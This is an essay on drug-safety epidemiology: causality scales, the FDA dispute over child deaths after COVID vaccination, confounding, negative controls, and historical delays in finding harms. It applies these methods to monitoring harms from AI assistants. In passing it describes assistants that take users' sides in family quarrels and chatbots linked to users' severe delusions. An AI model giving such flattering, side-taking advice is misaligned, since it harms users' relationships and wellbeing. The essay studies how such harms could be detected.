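Two further categories cover cases still waiting for data and reports that nobody can assess. The Naranjo scale, a common alternative, assigns points to the answers to similar questions. For example, a reaction that returned on rechallenge adds 2 points, and a plausible alternative cause subtracts 1.

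These tests work best when a reaction starts soon after a dose and fades soon after the last one. They are of little use for a cancer that appears after fifteen years, since stopping the drug won't cure it, or for the woman who stopped calling her sister. If she stopped asking the assistant for advice and the silence continued, the assistant could still have contributed to the rift, because hurt feelings on both sides may be prolonging it. Her case could hardly rate above "possible", since the forgotten birthday might explain the rift by itself. A saved conversation would still be better evidence than many medical records, because it would show whether she had already decided to stop calling before the assistant replied.

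### The dispute over child deaths at the FDA

The WHO-UMC categories were central to a public dispute about COVID-19 vaccines. On 28 November 2025, Prasad, then head of the FDA's vaccine centre, told its staff that at least 10 children had died "after and because of" vaccination (*Deaths in children due to COVID-19 vaccines and CBER's path forward*, 2025). The centre's safety reviewers had examined 96 child deaths reported to VAERS, and Prasad counted those they had linked to the vaccines, even where they rated the link only "possible".

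In a written review dated a week later, the same staff put the number at seven, with two probable cases and five possible ones. They rated no case certain, 62 unlikely and 27 unassessable. The review became public in May 2026, when Senator Johnson, who had accused officials of ignoring masked signals, attached it to a letter to the health secretary (Johnson, 2026).

Prasad's critics object mainly to the word "because" in his memo. CIDRAP's *Manufacturing a scandal*, an opinion article from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, describes two of the seven cases in detail. A healthy boy of 7 fell ill 12 days after his first dose and died two days later with myocarditis. Laboratory tests for the usual viruses found nothing, so the reviewers rated the case probable. A girl of 13 fell ill 15 days after her first dose and died the next day, also with myocarditis, but the laboratory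 found parvovirus B19, which can itself cause fatal myocarditis. The reviewers rated her case possible. Twelve former FDA commissioners also objected to the memo, writing that VAERS reports are unverified and need carefully designed investigations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *A dozen former FDA commissioners blast Prasad's proposed vaccine policy changes*.

Prasad argued that 10 deaths was an undercount, because many deaths go unreported and the reviewers had given the vaccines the benefit of the doubt. *New Information Disclosed* (Høeg, 2026) defends the memo. Høeg, who had raised the deaths inside the FDA that summer as an adviser, asks why the reviewers reduced their figure from 10 to seven after the memo leaked. One of the cases they dropped was a 15-year-old boy who had myocarditis and drowned six days after vaccination. Høeg also doubts the parvovirus explanation, because pathologists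 often find traces of the virus in people it did not kill. In a second letter, Johnson (2026) wrote that the reason for the reduction remained unknown.

Høeg accepts that case reports rarely establish a cause with certainty, and CIDRAP accepts that the vaccines can, rarely, cause fatal myocarditis. The staff thought the evidence strong enough to recommend a label warning about such deaths. That finding is serious, but it doesn't support Prasad's claim that at least 10 children died because of vaccination. A count of probable and possible cases may include deaths the vaccine didn't cause. The true number could be lower than seven if other illnesses explain the possible cases, or higher if some deaths went unreported. Prasad's point about under-reporting is weaker here than for most drugs, because the vaccines' emergency authorisations required providers to report every death after vaccination,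 whatever its cause.

In a campaign this large, timing alone is poor evidence that the vaccine caused a death. The FDA reviewers cite an estimate that 0.3 to 3.6 of every 100,000 people under 35 die suddenly from heart problems each year. Suppose 20 million children receive two doses each, and investigators count deaths in the 14 days after each dose. If those rates apply to children, about 5 to 55 of them would die suddenly from heart problems in those 28 days even if the vaccine were harmless. Finding myocarditis at autopsy narrows the possible causes of a death, but infections can also cause myocarditis.

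Case reports can't show how often a harm occurs. CIDRAP compares the seven deaths with more than 138 million doses, but those doses were distributed for children under 12, and six of the seven children who died were 13 or older. It is even harder to judge from such reports whether vaccinating children did more good than harm. Prasad wrote that it was possible that vaccine regulation had harmed more children than it saved, but also that nobody knows whether it saved lives on balance.

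### Searching health records

Investigators can estimate rates through active surveillance, searching the records of a defined population for harms instead of waiting for reports. An English study cited by CIDRAP linked national records on 5.1 million children and found a small excess of myocarditis in adolescents after their second Pfizer dose, but no excess in children aged 5 to 11.

The FDA's main system for this is called Sentinel. It uses insurance claims and, increasingly, electronic health records, which stay with the insurers and health systems that hold them. A typical study has four steps:

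1. Each partner converts its records to a common format, so that a prescription or diagnosis looks the same everywhere.
2. The FDA defines the exposure, such as a first prescription after a year without one, and the diagnoses that count as the harm.
3. It chooses a comparison group, often new users of another drug for the same condition.
4. Every partner runs the same program on its own records and returns summary results, which the FDA combines.

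The blood thinner dabigatran shows what a comparison group adds to spontaneous reports. After its approval in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding in people who took it. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) described a check in Sentinel's pilot version, which found that new users of dabigatran did not bleed more often than new users of warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors had known about bleeding on warfarin for decades and had probably stopped reporting it.

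That first comparison did little to adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. *Cardiovascular, Bleeding, and Mortality Risks in Elderly Medicare Patients* (Graham, Reichman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 134,000 older patients after matching them on medical history. Dabigatran users had about a third as many brain haemorrhages as warfarin users, but 28% more bleeding from the stomach and gut, a harm the earlier comparison had not shown.

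Even good records have gaps. A pharmacy claim shows that a patient collected a drug but not that they took it, and Americans change insurers often enough that ten years of continuous records are hard to find.

An AI equivalent of Sentinel would face a more basic difficulty in linking exposure to harm. An insurer has a patient's prescriptions and diagnoses in the same file, so it can count harms among exposed people without sharing anyone's records. A developer knows which users received advice that took sides in a family conflict, but not which of them stopped speaking to a sister. Any evidence of the rift would be in phone records or surveys that someone else holds. Linking that evidence to the developer's records would require a common identifier and users' consent, and those who consented might differ from those who refused.

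### How confounding misleads

Confounding is a false or distorted association that occurs when some other factor affects both exposure and outcome. For example, people who carry lighters get more lung cancer because smokers are more likely to carry lighters. In confounding by indication, the other factor is the reason for prescribing the drug. For example, doctors may choose degarelix for a patient with prostate cancer because the patient also has heart trouble.

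Studies of paracetamol in pregnancy show how a small amount of confounding can cause alarm. Women take paracetamol for fever, infection, pain and migraine, and any of these, or the genes behind some of them, might be linked to autism in the child. In *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children's Risk of Autism, ADHD, and Intellectual Disability*, Ahlqvist, Sjöqvist and colleagues (2024) followed nearly 2.5 million children born in Sweden between 1995 and 2019. After they adjusted for many recorded differences between families, the rate of autism was 5% higher in children whose mothers had used paracetamol (95% confidence interval 2% to 8%). With so many children in the study, chance could not easily explain even this small difference.

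The researchers then compared siblings whose mother had used paracetamol in one pregnancy but not the other. Siblings share a mother, much of their upbringing and about half of the genes that vary between people. The excess disappeared, and the rate in exposed children was 2% lower than in their unexposed siblings, with a confidence interval from 7% lower to 4% higher. Results for attention deficit disorder and intellectual disability were similar.

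Swedish records showed paracetamol use in only 7.5% of the pregnancies, though surveys elsewhere suggest that about half of pregnant women take it. Many siblings recorded as unexposed must therefore have been exposed, which would make the sibling comparison understate any real difference. But missing records affected the first analysis too, and it found an excess of only 5%. When the FDA moved to add a warning to paracetamol labels in September 2025, it acknowledged that nobody had established a causal link.

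Hormone therapy after menopause is the best-known example of confounding in medicine. In the Nurses' Health Study, which followed American nurses for decades, women taking hormones had about 40% less coronary heart disease than women who had never taken them. Many doctors prescribed hormones partly to protect the heart. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women to oestrogen with a progestin or to a placebo. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002) reported that the women on hormones had 29% more coronary heart disease, about 7 extra cases a year for every 10,000 women. Researchers no longer think confounding explains the whole difference between the two studies.

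Researchers at first blamed the contradiction mostly on who chose to take hormones. These women were generally richer, healthier and more likely to see a doctor, all of which go with less heart disease. Later work changed the interpretation of both studies. Women in the trial were 63 on average, much older than most women who start hormones. *Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Risk of Cardiovascular Disease by Age and Years Since Menopause* (Rossouw, Prentice and colleagues, 2007) combined this trial with a companion trial of oestrogen alone. Heart disease was 28% more common with hormones among women at least 20 years past menopause. It was 24% less common with hormones among women less than 10 years past menopause, though chance could explain that difference.

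Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) found another part of the explanation in *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments*. The original nurses' analysis had compared current users with women who had never used hormones. A woman who started hormones, had a heart attack and stopped before the next questionnaire did not count as a current user. Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the data from the moment each woman started, as a trial would. The protective effect almost vanished, and in the first two years heart disease was 42% more common among women who started, though this estimate had wide uncertainty.

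In November 2025 the FDA moved to remove the boxed warnings about heart disease from hormone products, partly because of the evidence on younger women. The products are still not approved for preventing heart disease.

An AI developer could easily repeat the error in the nurses' analysis. If it surveys only current users, it misses everyone who took the AI's advice, regretted it and left. To find the harm, it would have to follow people from their first conversation and keep following them after they quit.

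### Designs that reduce confounding

Adjustment removes only the confounding that someone has measured. Several study designs reduce the rest.

An active comparator is another treatment for the same condition, such as warfarin for dabigatran. Both groups of patients have an irregular heartbeat and a doctor who thinks they need treatment, so they resemble each other more than either resembles the general public. For the side-taking assistant, a natural comparison group is people who took a similar quarrel to a helpline or an online forum. Comparing the assistant's users with people who asked nobody would mostly measure the effect of having a quarrel. Another AI assistant is a poor comparator if it also takes the user's side, because the comparison would hide the effects of the norm they share, as report statistics do.

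A self-controlled design compares each person with themselves at other times. Suppose that 100 children had a seizure in a given year, 12 of them in the two weeks after a vaccination and 88 in the other 351 days. The ratio of the daily rates is

(12 / 14) / (88 / 351) ≈ 3.4

so seizures were about 3.4 times as frequent just after vaccination. Genes, family income and anything else that stays constant over the year cancel out. The design needs a short exposure and a harm that follows quickly, so it suits seizures after vaccination and is nearly useless for a harm that builds up over ten years. It also fails when something that changes over time prompts the exposure. A woman asks an assistant about her sister in the very week that they quarrel, so she would probably call less often that month whatever the answer was.

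A negative control is an exposure that investigators are confident doesn't cause the harm under study, or an outcome they are confident the drug doesn't cause. If a study finds a link anyway, its method is biased. Yakura and colleagues ran this kind of check in their study of spoken English when they tested false release dates for ChatGPT and found no effect. To study damaged relationships, researchers could look at people who use an assistant heavily for spreadsheets. Spreadsheet help doesn't cause family quarrels, so if these people fall out with relatives more than others do, something about heavy users is producing the association.

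A large set of negative controls shows how much bias to expect, and researchers can use it to correct a result. Suppose that a method, applied to many harmless drugs, gives estimates whose natural logarithms average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.25, apart from chance error. The same method then finds that a new drug raises the risk of a harm by 50%, and the standard error of the logarithm is 0.15. The usual test divides ln 1.5, or 0.405, by 0.15. The result is 2.7, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007. The calibrated test subtracts the average bias and includes its spread:

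(0.405 − 0.10) / √(0.25² + 0.15²) ≈ 1.05

The p-value rises to about 0.3, so the finding is no longer remarkable.

Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) introduced this method in *Interpreting observational studies*. They copied the designs of three published drug safety studies, each different, and applied them to drugs they believed did not cause the harm in question. The designs produced statistically significant effects much more often than the 5% expected by chance. Applying similar corrections to published research, they estimated that at least 54% of findings with p below 0.05 would no longer be significant.

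Some of the 54% of reported harms may still be real, because a calibrated test is more cautious and so misses more real harms. Its reliability also depends on how well the negative controls match the drug under study. But these studies had coded diagnoses and dated prescriptions. Observational studies of AI and family life will have much worse data, so a modest association with p = 0.03 should persuade very few people.

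### Loneliness among chatbot users

Loneliness is probably the AI harm most open to confounding, because lonely people have an obvious reason to talk to a chatbot. Suppose that 20% of adults are lonely, and that 60% of lonely people and 20% of the rest become heavy chatbot users. A year later, 70% of those who were lonely still are, and 10% of the others have become lonely, regardless of chatbot use. Chatbots have no effect in this invented example, yet 36% of heavy users are lonely at the end of the year, compared with 17% of everyone else.

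A randomised trial avoids this problem for whatever the researchers assign. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI researchers, who randomly assigned 981 people to nine versions of a daily chatbot task for four weeks. The versions combined three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). None of the assigned differences had a significant effect on loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

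Participants could also use the chatbot for longer than the study required. Those who chose to use it more had worse results on all the measures, whichever version they had. The researchers did not assign this extra use, and people may have talked to the chatbot more because they felt lonely or had a bad month. The result could therefore mean that heavy use harms people, as many readers concluded, that lonely people seek company, or both, just as it could in a study without any randomisation.

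The null result on the assigned versions also covers only differences between kinds of conversation. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it could not show how using one compares with not using one. If the groups were about equal in size, each of the three modes had about 327 people, and a simple comparison between two of them would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations. That threshold is several times as large as the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion.

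Participants were on average slightly less lonely at the end than at the start, but that can happen without a chatbot. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness also fell significantly in the control group. The researchers thought this was probably because they measured people repeatedly. Without that group, they would have attributed the whole improvement to the chatbot.

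*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial with the comparison Fang and colleagues lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. Together, the trials are moderately reassuring about a few weeks of light use. They provide little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours every night, because researchers cannot ethically assign anyone to do that for years.

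### Releases at different times in different places

When nobody can run a trial, differences in when places get a product can sometimes help show whether it caused a harm. If the product reaches one country or town before another for reasons unrelated to how people there are faring, the places that don't have it yet can serve as the comparison group. Researchers call this a natural experiment.

The usual calculation is a difference in differences. Suppose the share of adults who speak to a sibling every week falls from 50% to 44% in a country that gets an assistant in January, and from 48% to 45% in a neighbouring country that doesn't have it yet. The share fell by 6 points in the first country and 3 in the second, so the estimated effect is a fall of 3 points. This estimate is right only if the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. Researchers can't prove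 that, but they can check whether it changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

Facebook's early history was a good natural experiment, because the company opened the site to one group of American colleges after another from 2004. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched those dates to a long-running survey of students' health. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived at their college, compared with students at colleges that didn't yet have it. Because most students on a campus joined at about the same time, this kind of study also captures some effects that a trial on scattered individuals misses. But the study was published some 18 years after the site opened, when almost everyone had long been exposed to social media.

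A few such accidents have occurred with AI products. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks in April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools for getting around such blocks rose at the same time, so many of the people counted as unexposed probably still had access. Meta's assistant reached the European Union in March 2025, about a year and a half after its American launch. That delay would be of limited use for studying a norm that assistants share, because Europeans already had ChatGPT.

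The length of time between releases in different countries matters most for delayed harms. If one country gets an assistant six months after another, researchers have six months to compare exposed people with unexposed ones. Ten years after the first release, they can only compare ten years of exposure with nine and a half. A harm that takes five years to appear would show up in the two countries only six months apart, and the difference between them would be small and short-lived.

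Once everyone is exposed, researchers can still compare heavy users with light users, but that brings back the confounding that affects studies of loneliness. They can look at trends over time, though many other things change in the same years. They can also randomly assign people to stop, which is dechallenge on a larger scale. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of Americans to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The people who left were slightly happier and spent more time with friends and family. Their friends were still on Facebook, so the experiment, like a trial on a small share of users, could not show what would happen if everyone left.

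## Harms that took years to find, in drugs and in widely adopted advice

Comparison groups disappear as a drug or norm spreads, so it matters how long people usually take to find a harm. Past cases give some idea, including two pieces of advice that spread widely with no drug regulator watching them. The delay between first exposure and correction has four parts:

total delay = latency + time to signal + time to confirmation + time to correction

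- Latency runs from exposure until the harm appears.
- Time to signal runs from the first harms until someone publishes a suspicion about the cause.
- Time to confirmation runs from that suspicion until studies with a comparison group support it.
- Time to correction runs from then until a regulator or profession changes the warning, the advice or the product.

The four parts together took about five days for the GPT-4o update. Better monitoring can shorten every part except latency, which sets a minimum for the total delay. If a million people a year start taking a drug whose harm takes 15 years to appear, 15 million will have taken it before anyone can notice a case. The parts don't always come in order, because regulators sometimes act on an unconfirmed suspicion.

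### How long drug withdrawals took

Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for every medicine that a company or regulator had withdrawn over a suspected adverse reaction since 1950. For each of the 462 they found, they searched for the first published report of that reaction. The intervals in the table are medians, so they don't add up exactly.

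| Interval | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The first interval covers latency and time to signal, and the second covers confirmation and correction. Both intervals concern withdrawal, the most drastic step, so they aren't comparable with the 4.2-year median time to a first safety event, which was usually a milder action.

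The time from a drug's launch to the first report of harm has shortened over the decades, and Onakpoya and colleagues credit better monitoring. Some of the improvement must be an artefact of the review's cutoff. The last withdrawals it covers date from 2013, so a drug launched in 2005 could be included only if it was withdrawn within eight years. The cutoff should also have shortened the time from first report to withdrawal, yet the researchers found no consistent improvement there. Regulators seem to hear of problems sooner but not to decide much faster, although withdrawals since 1985 have more often come within five years of the first report.

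Most of the products were withdrawn without confirmation. Case reports were the best evidence for 330 of the 462 products (71%, though the paper's abstract gives 72%). That share fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched since 2000, though the latter group has only 26 drugs. Case reports work best for quick, striking reactions, so the 462 products are probably a biased sample of harmful drugs. A drug that slightly raised the rate of a common disease ten years later would seldom have generated case reports, and may still be on sale.

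Drugs often stayed on sale long after a reported death. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2015), in *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, examined 95 drugs that regulators or companies withdrew because of deaths. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 38 stayed on the market for more than two years after the first reported death. A withdrawal in one country also did not always lead to withdrawals elsewhere. The first recorded death linked to the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew the drug in 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, while other countries kept it on sale with a changed label.

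### Diethylstilbestrol and a cancer in daughters

From 1938 to 1971, doctors prescribed the synthetic oestrogen diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage and premature birth. According to the case report *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*, an estimated two to four million pregnant women took it or a similar oestrogen. The harm that revealed the drug's danger appeared in their daughters.

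In the 1960s, doctors saw a cluster of women aged 15 to 22 with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina. Vaginal cancer is rare, usually involves a different cell type, and mostly affects women over 50. According to the epidemiologist Dick Clapp, one patient told her doctor that her mother had taken diethylstilbestrol while pregnant, which led other doctors to ask their own patients about the drug.

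Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, then compared eight patients with 32 healthy women, matching each patient with four women born at the same hospital at about the same time. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken the drug, and none of the healthy women's mothers had. Seven of the groups of five therefore had one exposed woman, and in each she was the patient. If the drug were harmless, the chance of this would be one in five for each group and (1/5)^7, about 1 in 78,000, for all seven.

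The paper appeared in April 1971, and in November the FDA warned doctors against using the drug in pregnancy. Doctors in some other countries went on prescribing it into the 1980s. In the United States, confirmation and correction came very quickly once someone had asked the right question. Much of the 33 years was due to the cancer's latency. *Cancer of the vagina*, a clinical review, puts most diagnoses between the ages of 14 and 22, with a small second peak at 42. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) still found higher rates in women born from 1947 to 1971 than in women born earlier.

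No monitoring system could have found this cancer before the first daughters reached their teens. A placebo-controlled trial reported by researchers in Chicago in 1953 was too small to detect it reliably at any age. About 840 women in the trial took the drug, so roughly 420 daughters were exposed. *Epidemiological studies of the effects of diethylstilboestrol* (1989) puts the risk of the cancer at about 1 in 1,000 by the age of 34, so fewer than one case would be expected among those daughters, even if someone had followed them all for three decades.

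But the Chicago trial had found that the drug did not prevent miscarriage. If doctors had stopped prescribing it then, they would have spared the daughters born over the next 18 years, even without knowing about the cancer. Checking that a treatment or a piece of advice helps is one of the few protections against harms that nobody can see yet.

### Medroxyprogesterone and brain tumours

Medroxyprogesterone acetate is a synthetic relative of the hormone progesterone, used as a contraceptive injection every three months and often sold as Depo-Provera. FDA's label, *DEPO-PROVERA CI (medroxyprogesterone acetate) injectable suspension*, gives 1959 as the year of the drug's first US approval. About 74 million women worldwide use injectable contraception. Long-term use of medroxyprogesterone acetate raises the risk of meningioma, a tumour in the lining of the brain. Most meningiomas are benign,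 but they can press on the brain, and surgery to remove them can cause lasting damage.

Roland, Froelich and Weill (2025), in *Medroxyprogesterone acetate and meningioma*, trace the suspected link to a 2000 case report of a man who developed the tumour after four years on the drug for kidney cancer. Several studies followed in Indonesia, where about a quarter of women use the drug's injectable form. In one hospital, 155 of 212 women who had surgery for meningioma had used it, and the odds of meningioma were about three times as high in users as in other women. Researchers outside Indonesia largely overlooked these studies. Most covered a single hospital, some had poorly matched comparison groups, and several appeared in journals that the main medical index doesn't cover.

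This changed with *Use of progestogens and the risk of intracranial meningioma* (Roland, Neumann and colleagues, 2024), a study based on French national health records that cover over 99% of the population. It compared 18,061 women who had surgery for meningioma between 2009 and 2018 with 90,305 controls, five for each patient, matched by age and area. Only about 0.2% of women of childbearing age in France use injectable contraception, and just nine patients and 11 controls had received the injection in the previous year. The odds ratio was 5.55, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 2.27 to 13.56.

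Nine patients is a small basis for a warning to 74 million women, but the study had good checks on its method. The copper coil, which contains no hormones, served as a negative control. Its odds ratio was 1.13, so the method may have a slight bias, but far too little to explain an odds ratio of 5.55. Cyproterone, a related drug that regulators already knew to cause meningioma, had an odds ratio of 19. Later studies supported the link, including *Hormonal contraceptives and the risk of meningioma*, which used Swedish registers and found an odds ratio of 5.49. An American study of private insurance claims found a smaller odds ratio of 1.68, which rose to 3.24 after more than three years of use.

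Indonesia had millions of users but no national records, and France, which did keep them, had very few users. This is probably much of the reason it took 24 years to get from the first case report to convincing evidence. Harm from AI advice could easily take long to detect for the same reason if the heaviest users live where nobody keeps good data on the outcome.

US labels took almost two more years to carry a warning. According to NBC News' *FDA approves label change for Depo-Provera, adding brain tumor warning*, the manufacturer, Pfizer, applied in February 2024 to add one to the injection and to two lower-dose pills. The FDA refused, writing that the available observational studies alone did not support a warning on products containing the drug. Europe and Canada added warnings also in 2024. Pfizer amended its application in June 2025, and the FDA approved a warning for the two versions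 of the injection on 12 December 2025. That date comes from the agency's letter, as cited in epocrates' *FDA adds brain tumor warning to Depo‑Provera label* (2025).

The refusal looks more defensible for the pills than for the injection, since the American claims study found no added risk from the oral form. The public account of the refusal comes from a court filing by Pfizer. More than 1,000 women are suing the company for failing to warn them, so it has an interest in showing that it tried to warn them.

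The risk to any one woman is low. The Medical Letter's *New Warning for Injectable Medroxyprogesterone* (2026) cites a study of more than 10 million American women. Among those who had used the injection for over four years or were at least 31, there were 7.39 meningiomas per 100,000 women a year, compared with 3.05 among controls. A doctor with 100 such patients would see one extra case about every 230 years, so no doctor could have noticed the pattern in their own practice. But Roland and colleagues (2025) estimate that the injection causes between 2,800 and 18,000 meningiomas a year worldwide.

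### Why rare and distinctive harms surface sooner

Herbst and colleagues needed 40 women to link diethylstilbestrol to cancer, while the French researchers needed 108,366 to link medroxyprogesterone to meningioma. The main reason for the difference is how many cases would have occurred without the drug. If that number is B, chance typically moves the count up or down by about √B, so extra cases from a drug, E, stand out only if E is at least two or three times √B. This table assumes 100 extra cases each time.

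| Cases expected anyway (B) | Typical chance variation (√B) | E / √B | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 0.3 | 1.001 |

Each row shows harm to 100 people. Anyone would notice the harm in the first row, a careful statistician might notice it in the second, and nobody could notice it in the third.

A larger study can overcome chance but not confounding. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that a single hidden factor can fully explain a relative risk of R only if it is at least R times as common among exposed people as among unexposed people. It is hard to imagine a factor 100 times as common in women who took diethylstilbestrol as in women who didn't, but easy to imagine one 10% more common among a drug's users. If that factor were a strong enough cause of the disease, it could account for the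 entire increase in risk in the second row.

People are also more likely to ask questions when a harm is distinctive, such as when a teenager develops a cancer normally seen in old women. A meningioma in a 57-year-old woman doesn't raise the same questions, because American doctors diagnose about 39,000 meningiomas a year.

The daughters of women who took diethylstilbestrol while pregnant also seem to have a slightly higher risk of breast cancer, one of the most common cancers in women. Researchers found evidence of this only decades after 1971, partly because the daughters first had to reach the age at which breast cancer is common, and partly because detecting a small increase in a common disease requires studying a great many women.

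For AI systems, the closest match to the vaginal cancer is probably the severe delusions that some chatbot users developed, which journalists soon noticed. An increase in rifts between relatives would be more like the breast cancer. Suppose that a million sibling rifts would begin every year without AI assistants, and that assistants add 10,000. Anyone counting rifts could easily detect that increase, because it is ten times the typical chance variation, but many other social changes could also explain a 1% rise. Monitoring that relies on striking cases will find the delusions first, and people may conclude that it has found all the harms.

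### Putting babies to sleep on their fronts

For decades, doctors and childcare books told parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Sleeping in this position roughly tripled the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexpected death of a baby for which investigators can find no cause. In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) compared the advice in 83 books and pamphlets with the evidence available at the time.

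A sign that front sleeping might be dangerous for babies appeared before the practice became the norm. In 1944 a New York pathologist named Abramson noted that two-thirds of babies whose deaths he classed as suffocation were lying face down, though most babies then slept on their backs. The state briefly campaigned against front sleeping. The next year a paediatrician named Woolley rejected the idea after covering babies' faces with blankets and finding that they still got enough oxygen. Woolley also objected that talk of suffocation made bereaved parents feel guilty.

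From the mid-1950s, many authors recommended putting babies to sleep on their fronts. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care* favoured the back in its 1955 edition but the front in 1956. Spock argued that a baby on its back might choke on vomit, and might flatten its head by always turning it the same way. This was plausible, but nobody had tested it. The book sold about 50 million copies, according to *How to review and assess a systematic review and meta-analysis article*. The last book to recommend the front dates from 1988.

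Gilbert and colleagues conclude that the evidence against front sleeping was sufficient by 1970. Two studies published by then compared babies who had died with living ones, and pooling them gives an odds ratio of 2.93 for front against back sleeping (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). Their conclusion is generous, since the interval nearly reaches 1 and hardly anyone pooled studies in 1970. When front sleeping is compared with all other positions, the link became statistically significant only in 1986, after five studies. Still, a threefold risk of death ought to have prompted more research, but no study of sleeping position appeared between 1970 and 1986. Several researchers collected data on it during those years but did not publish them. The lead researcher on the 1970 study doubted his own result. Another researcher reported that 85% of victims in a large American study were found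 on their fronts and asserted, without data, that other babies slept that way too.

The norm also hid some of its own harm. The pooled odds ratio for front sleeping was 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed and 6.91 in later ones. Gilbert and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a "healthy adopter" effect. Families who follow current health advice tend to be better off, and their babies are at lower risk whatever position they sleep in. When the advice was to put babies on their fronts, front-sleeping babies tended to come from these families, which made the position look less dangerous. After the advice reversed, the same effect made front sleeping look more dangerous.

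A rough calculation shows how strong the effect could be. Let T be the true ratio, and let h be the underlying risk in families who follow advice divided by that in other families. The measured ratio is T × h before the change and T / h after it. If h was the same in both periods, T is √(2.95 × 6.91), or about 4.5, and h is about 0.65. The researchers' model, which adjusts for how common front sleeping was, gives a ratio of 4.9. Some of the difference may have other causes, such as bereaved parents' reluctance to admit they had ignored the new advice.

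People who follow an AI system's advice carefully may also differ from those who don't in ways that affect their relationships. If they are more conscientious than average, a study could find little harm even from bad advice.

Some countries corrected the mistake quickly once campaigns began. Britain's campaign started in late 1991. American paediatricians recommended the back or side in 1992, and a national campaign followed in 1994, according to *Implementing a hospital-based safe to sleep program*. SIDS fell by 50% to 70% in many countries. Change was slower elsewhere. Finland revised its guidelines in 2000, but its maternity clinics often kept recommending the side for several years, according to *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland*. That study also found more babies with flattened heads as back sleeping spread, a disadvantage Spock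 had identified.

Gilbert and colleagues estimate that the advice caused 11,000 deaths in England and Wales between 1974 and 1991, assuming that the death rate would otherwise have been 0.6 per 1,000 births throughout, as it was in the year after the campaign. They call this figure crude, and it may be too high because the British campaign also warned parents about smoking and overheating. They put the number of deaths in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia at 50,000 or more. An earlier review would not have prevented all of these deaths, since doctors would have needed time to accept it. Even if the true figures are half as large, the advice did far more harm than most withdrawn drugs.

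This harm could have been found quickly, because about 90% of SIDS deaths occur in the first six months of life. A trial before the advice spread could have detected it, though it would have been larger than most drug trials. If the risk is 0.6 per 1,000 for babies who sleep on their backs and three times that for babies who sleep on their fronts, then by the standard sample-size formula a trial would need about 13,000 babies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. England and Wales had enough births to complete such a trial in a year or two, so it could have ended before 1960.

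Spontaneous reporting would have been much less effective, because few parents would have suspected their own doctor's advice, and reporting forms cover products. Active surveillance was the most practical tool. Health visitors already called on new parents, and if they had recorded each baby's sleeping position, officials could have linked those records to death certificates every year. This would probably have revealed the danger by the early 1960s, some 30 years before the British campaign.

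### Pain as the fifth vital sign

The four vital signs are temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure. In 1995 James Campbell, then president of the American Pain Society, argued that doctors would treat pain properly if they measured it as zealously as these four. Many patients, including people dying of cancer, were getting too little pain relief. The society promoted the slogan "pain: the fifth vital sign", and large institutions took it up. In 1999 the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, told its staff to record a pain score from 0 to 10 at every visit. From January 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, required them to assess pain in all patients. From late 2012 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, tied a small part of hospitals' payments to a patient survey that included questions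 about pain control.

Over the same period, overdose deaths involving prescription opioids rose from about 3,400 in 1999 to 17,000 in 2017. Critics blame the norm for some of this increase, because a high pain score pressures staff to prescribe something.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a Florida cancer centre that had begun to treat patients according to their pain scores. *The Efficacy and Safety of Pain Management Before and After Implementation of Hospital-Wide Pain Management Standards* (Vila et al., 2005) reports that patients became more satisfied with their pain relief, but cases of dangerous over-sedation from opioids rose from 11 to 24.5 per 100,000 patient-days.

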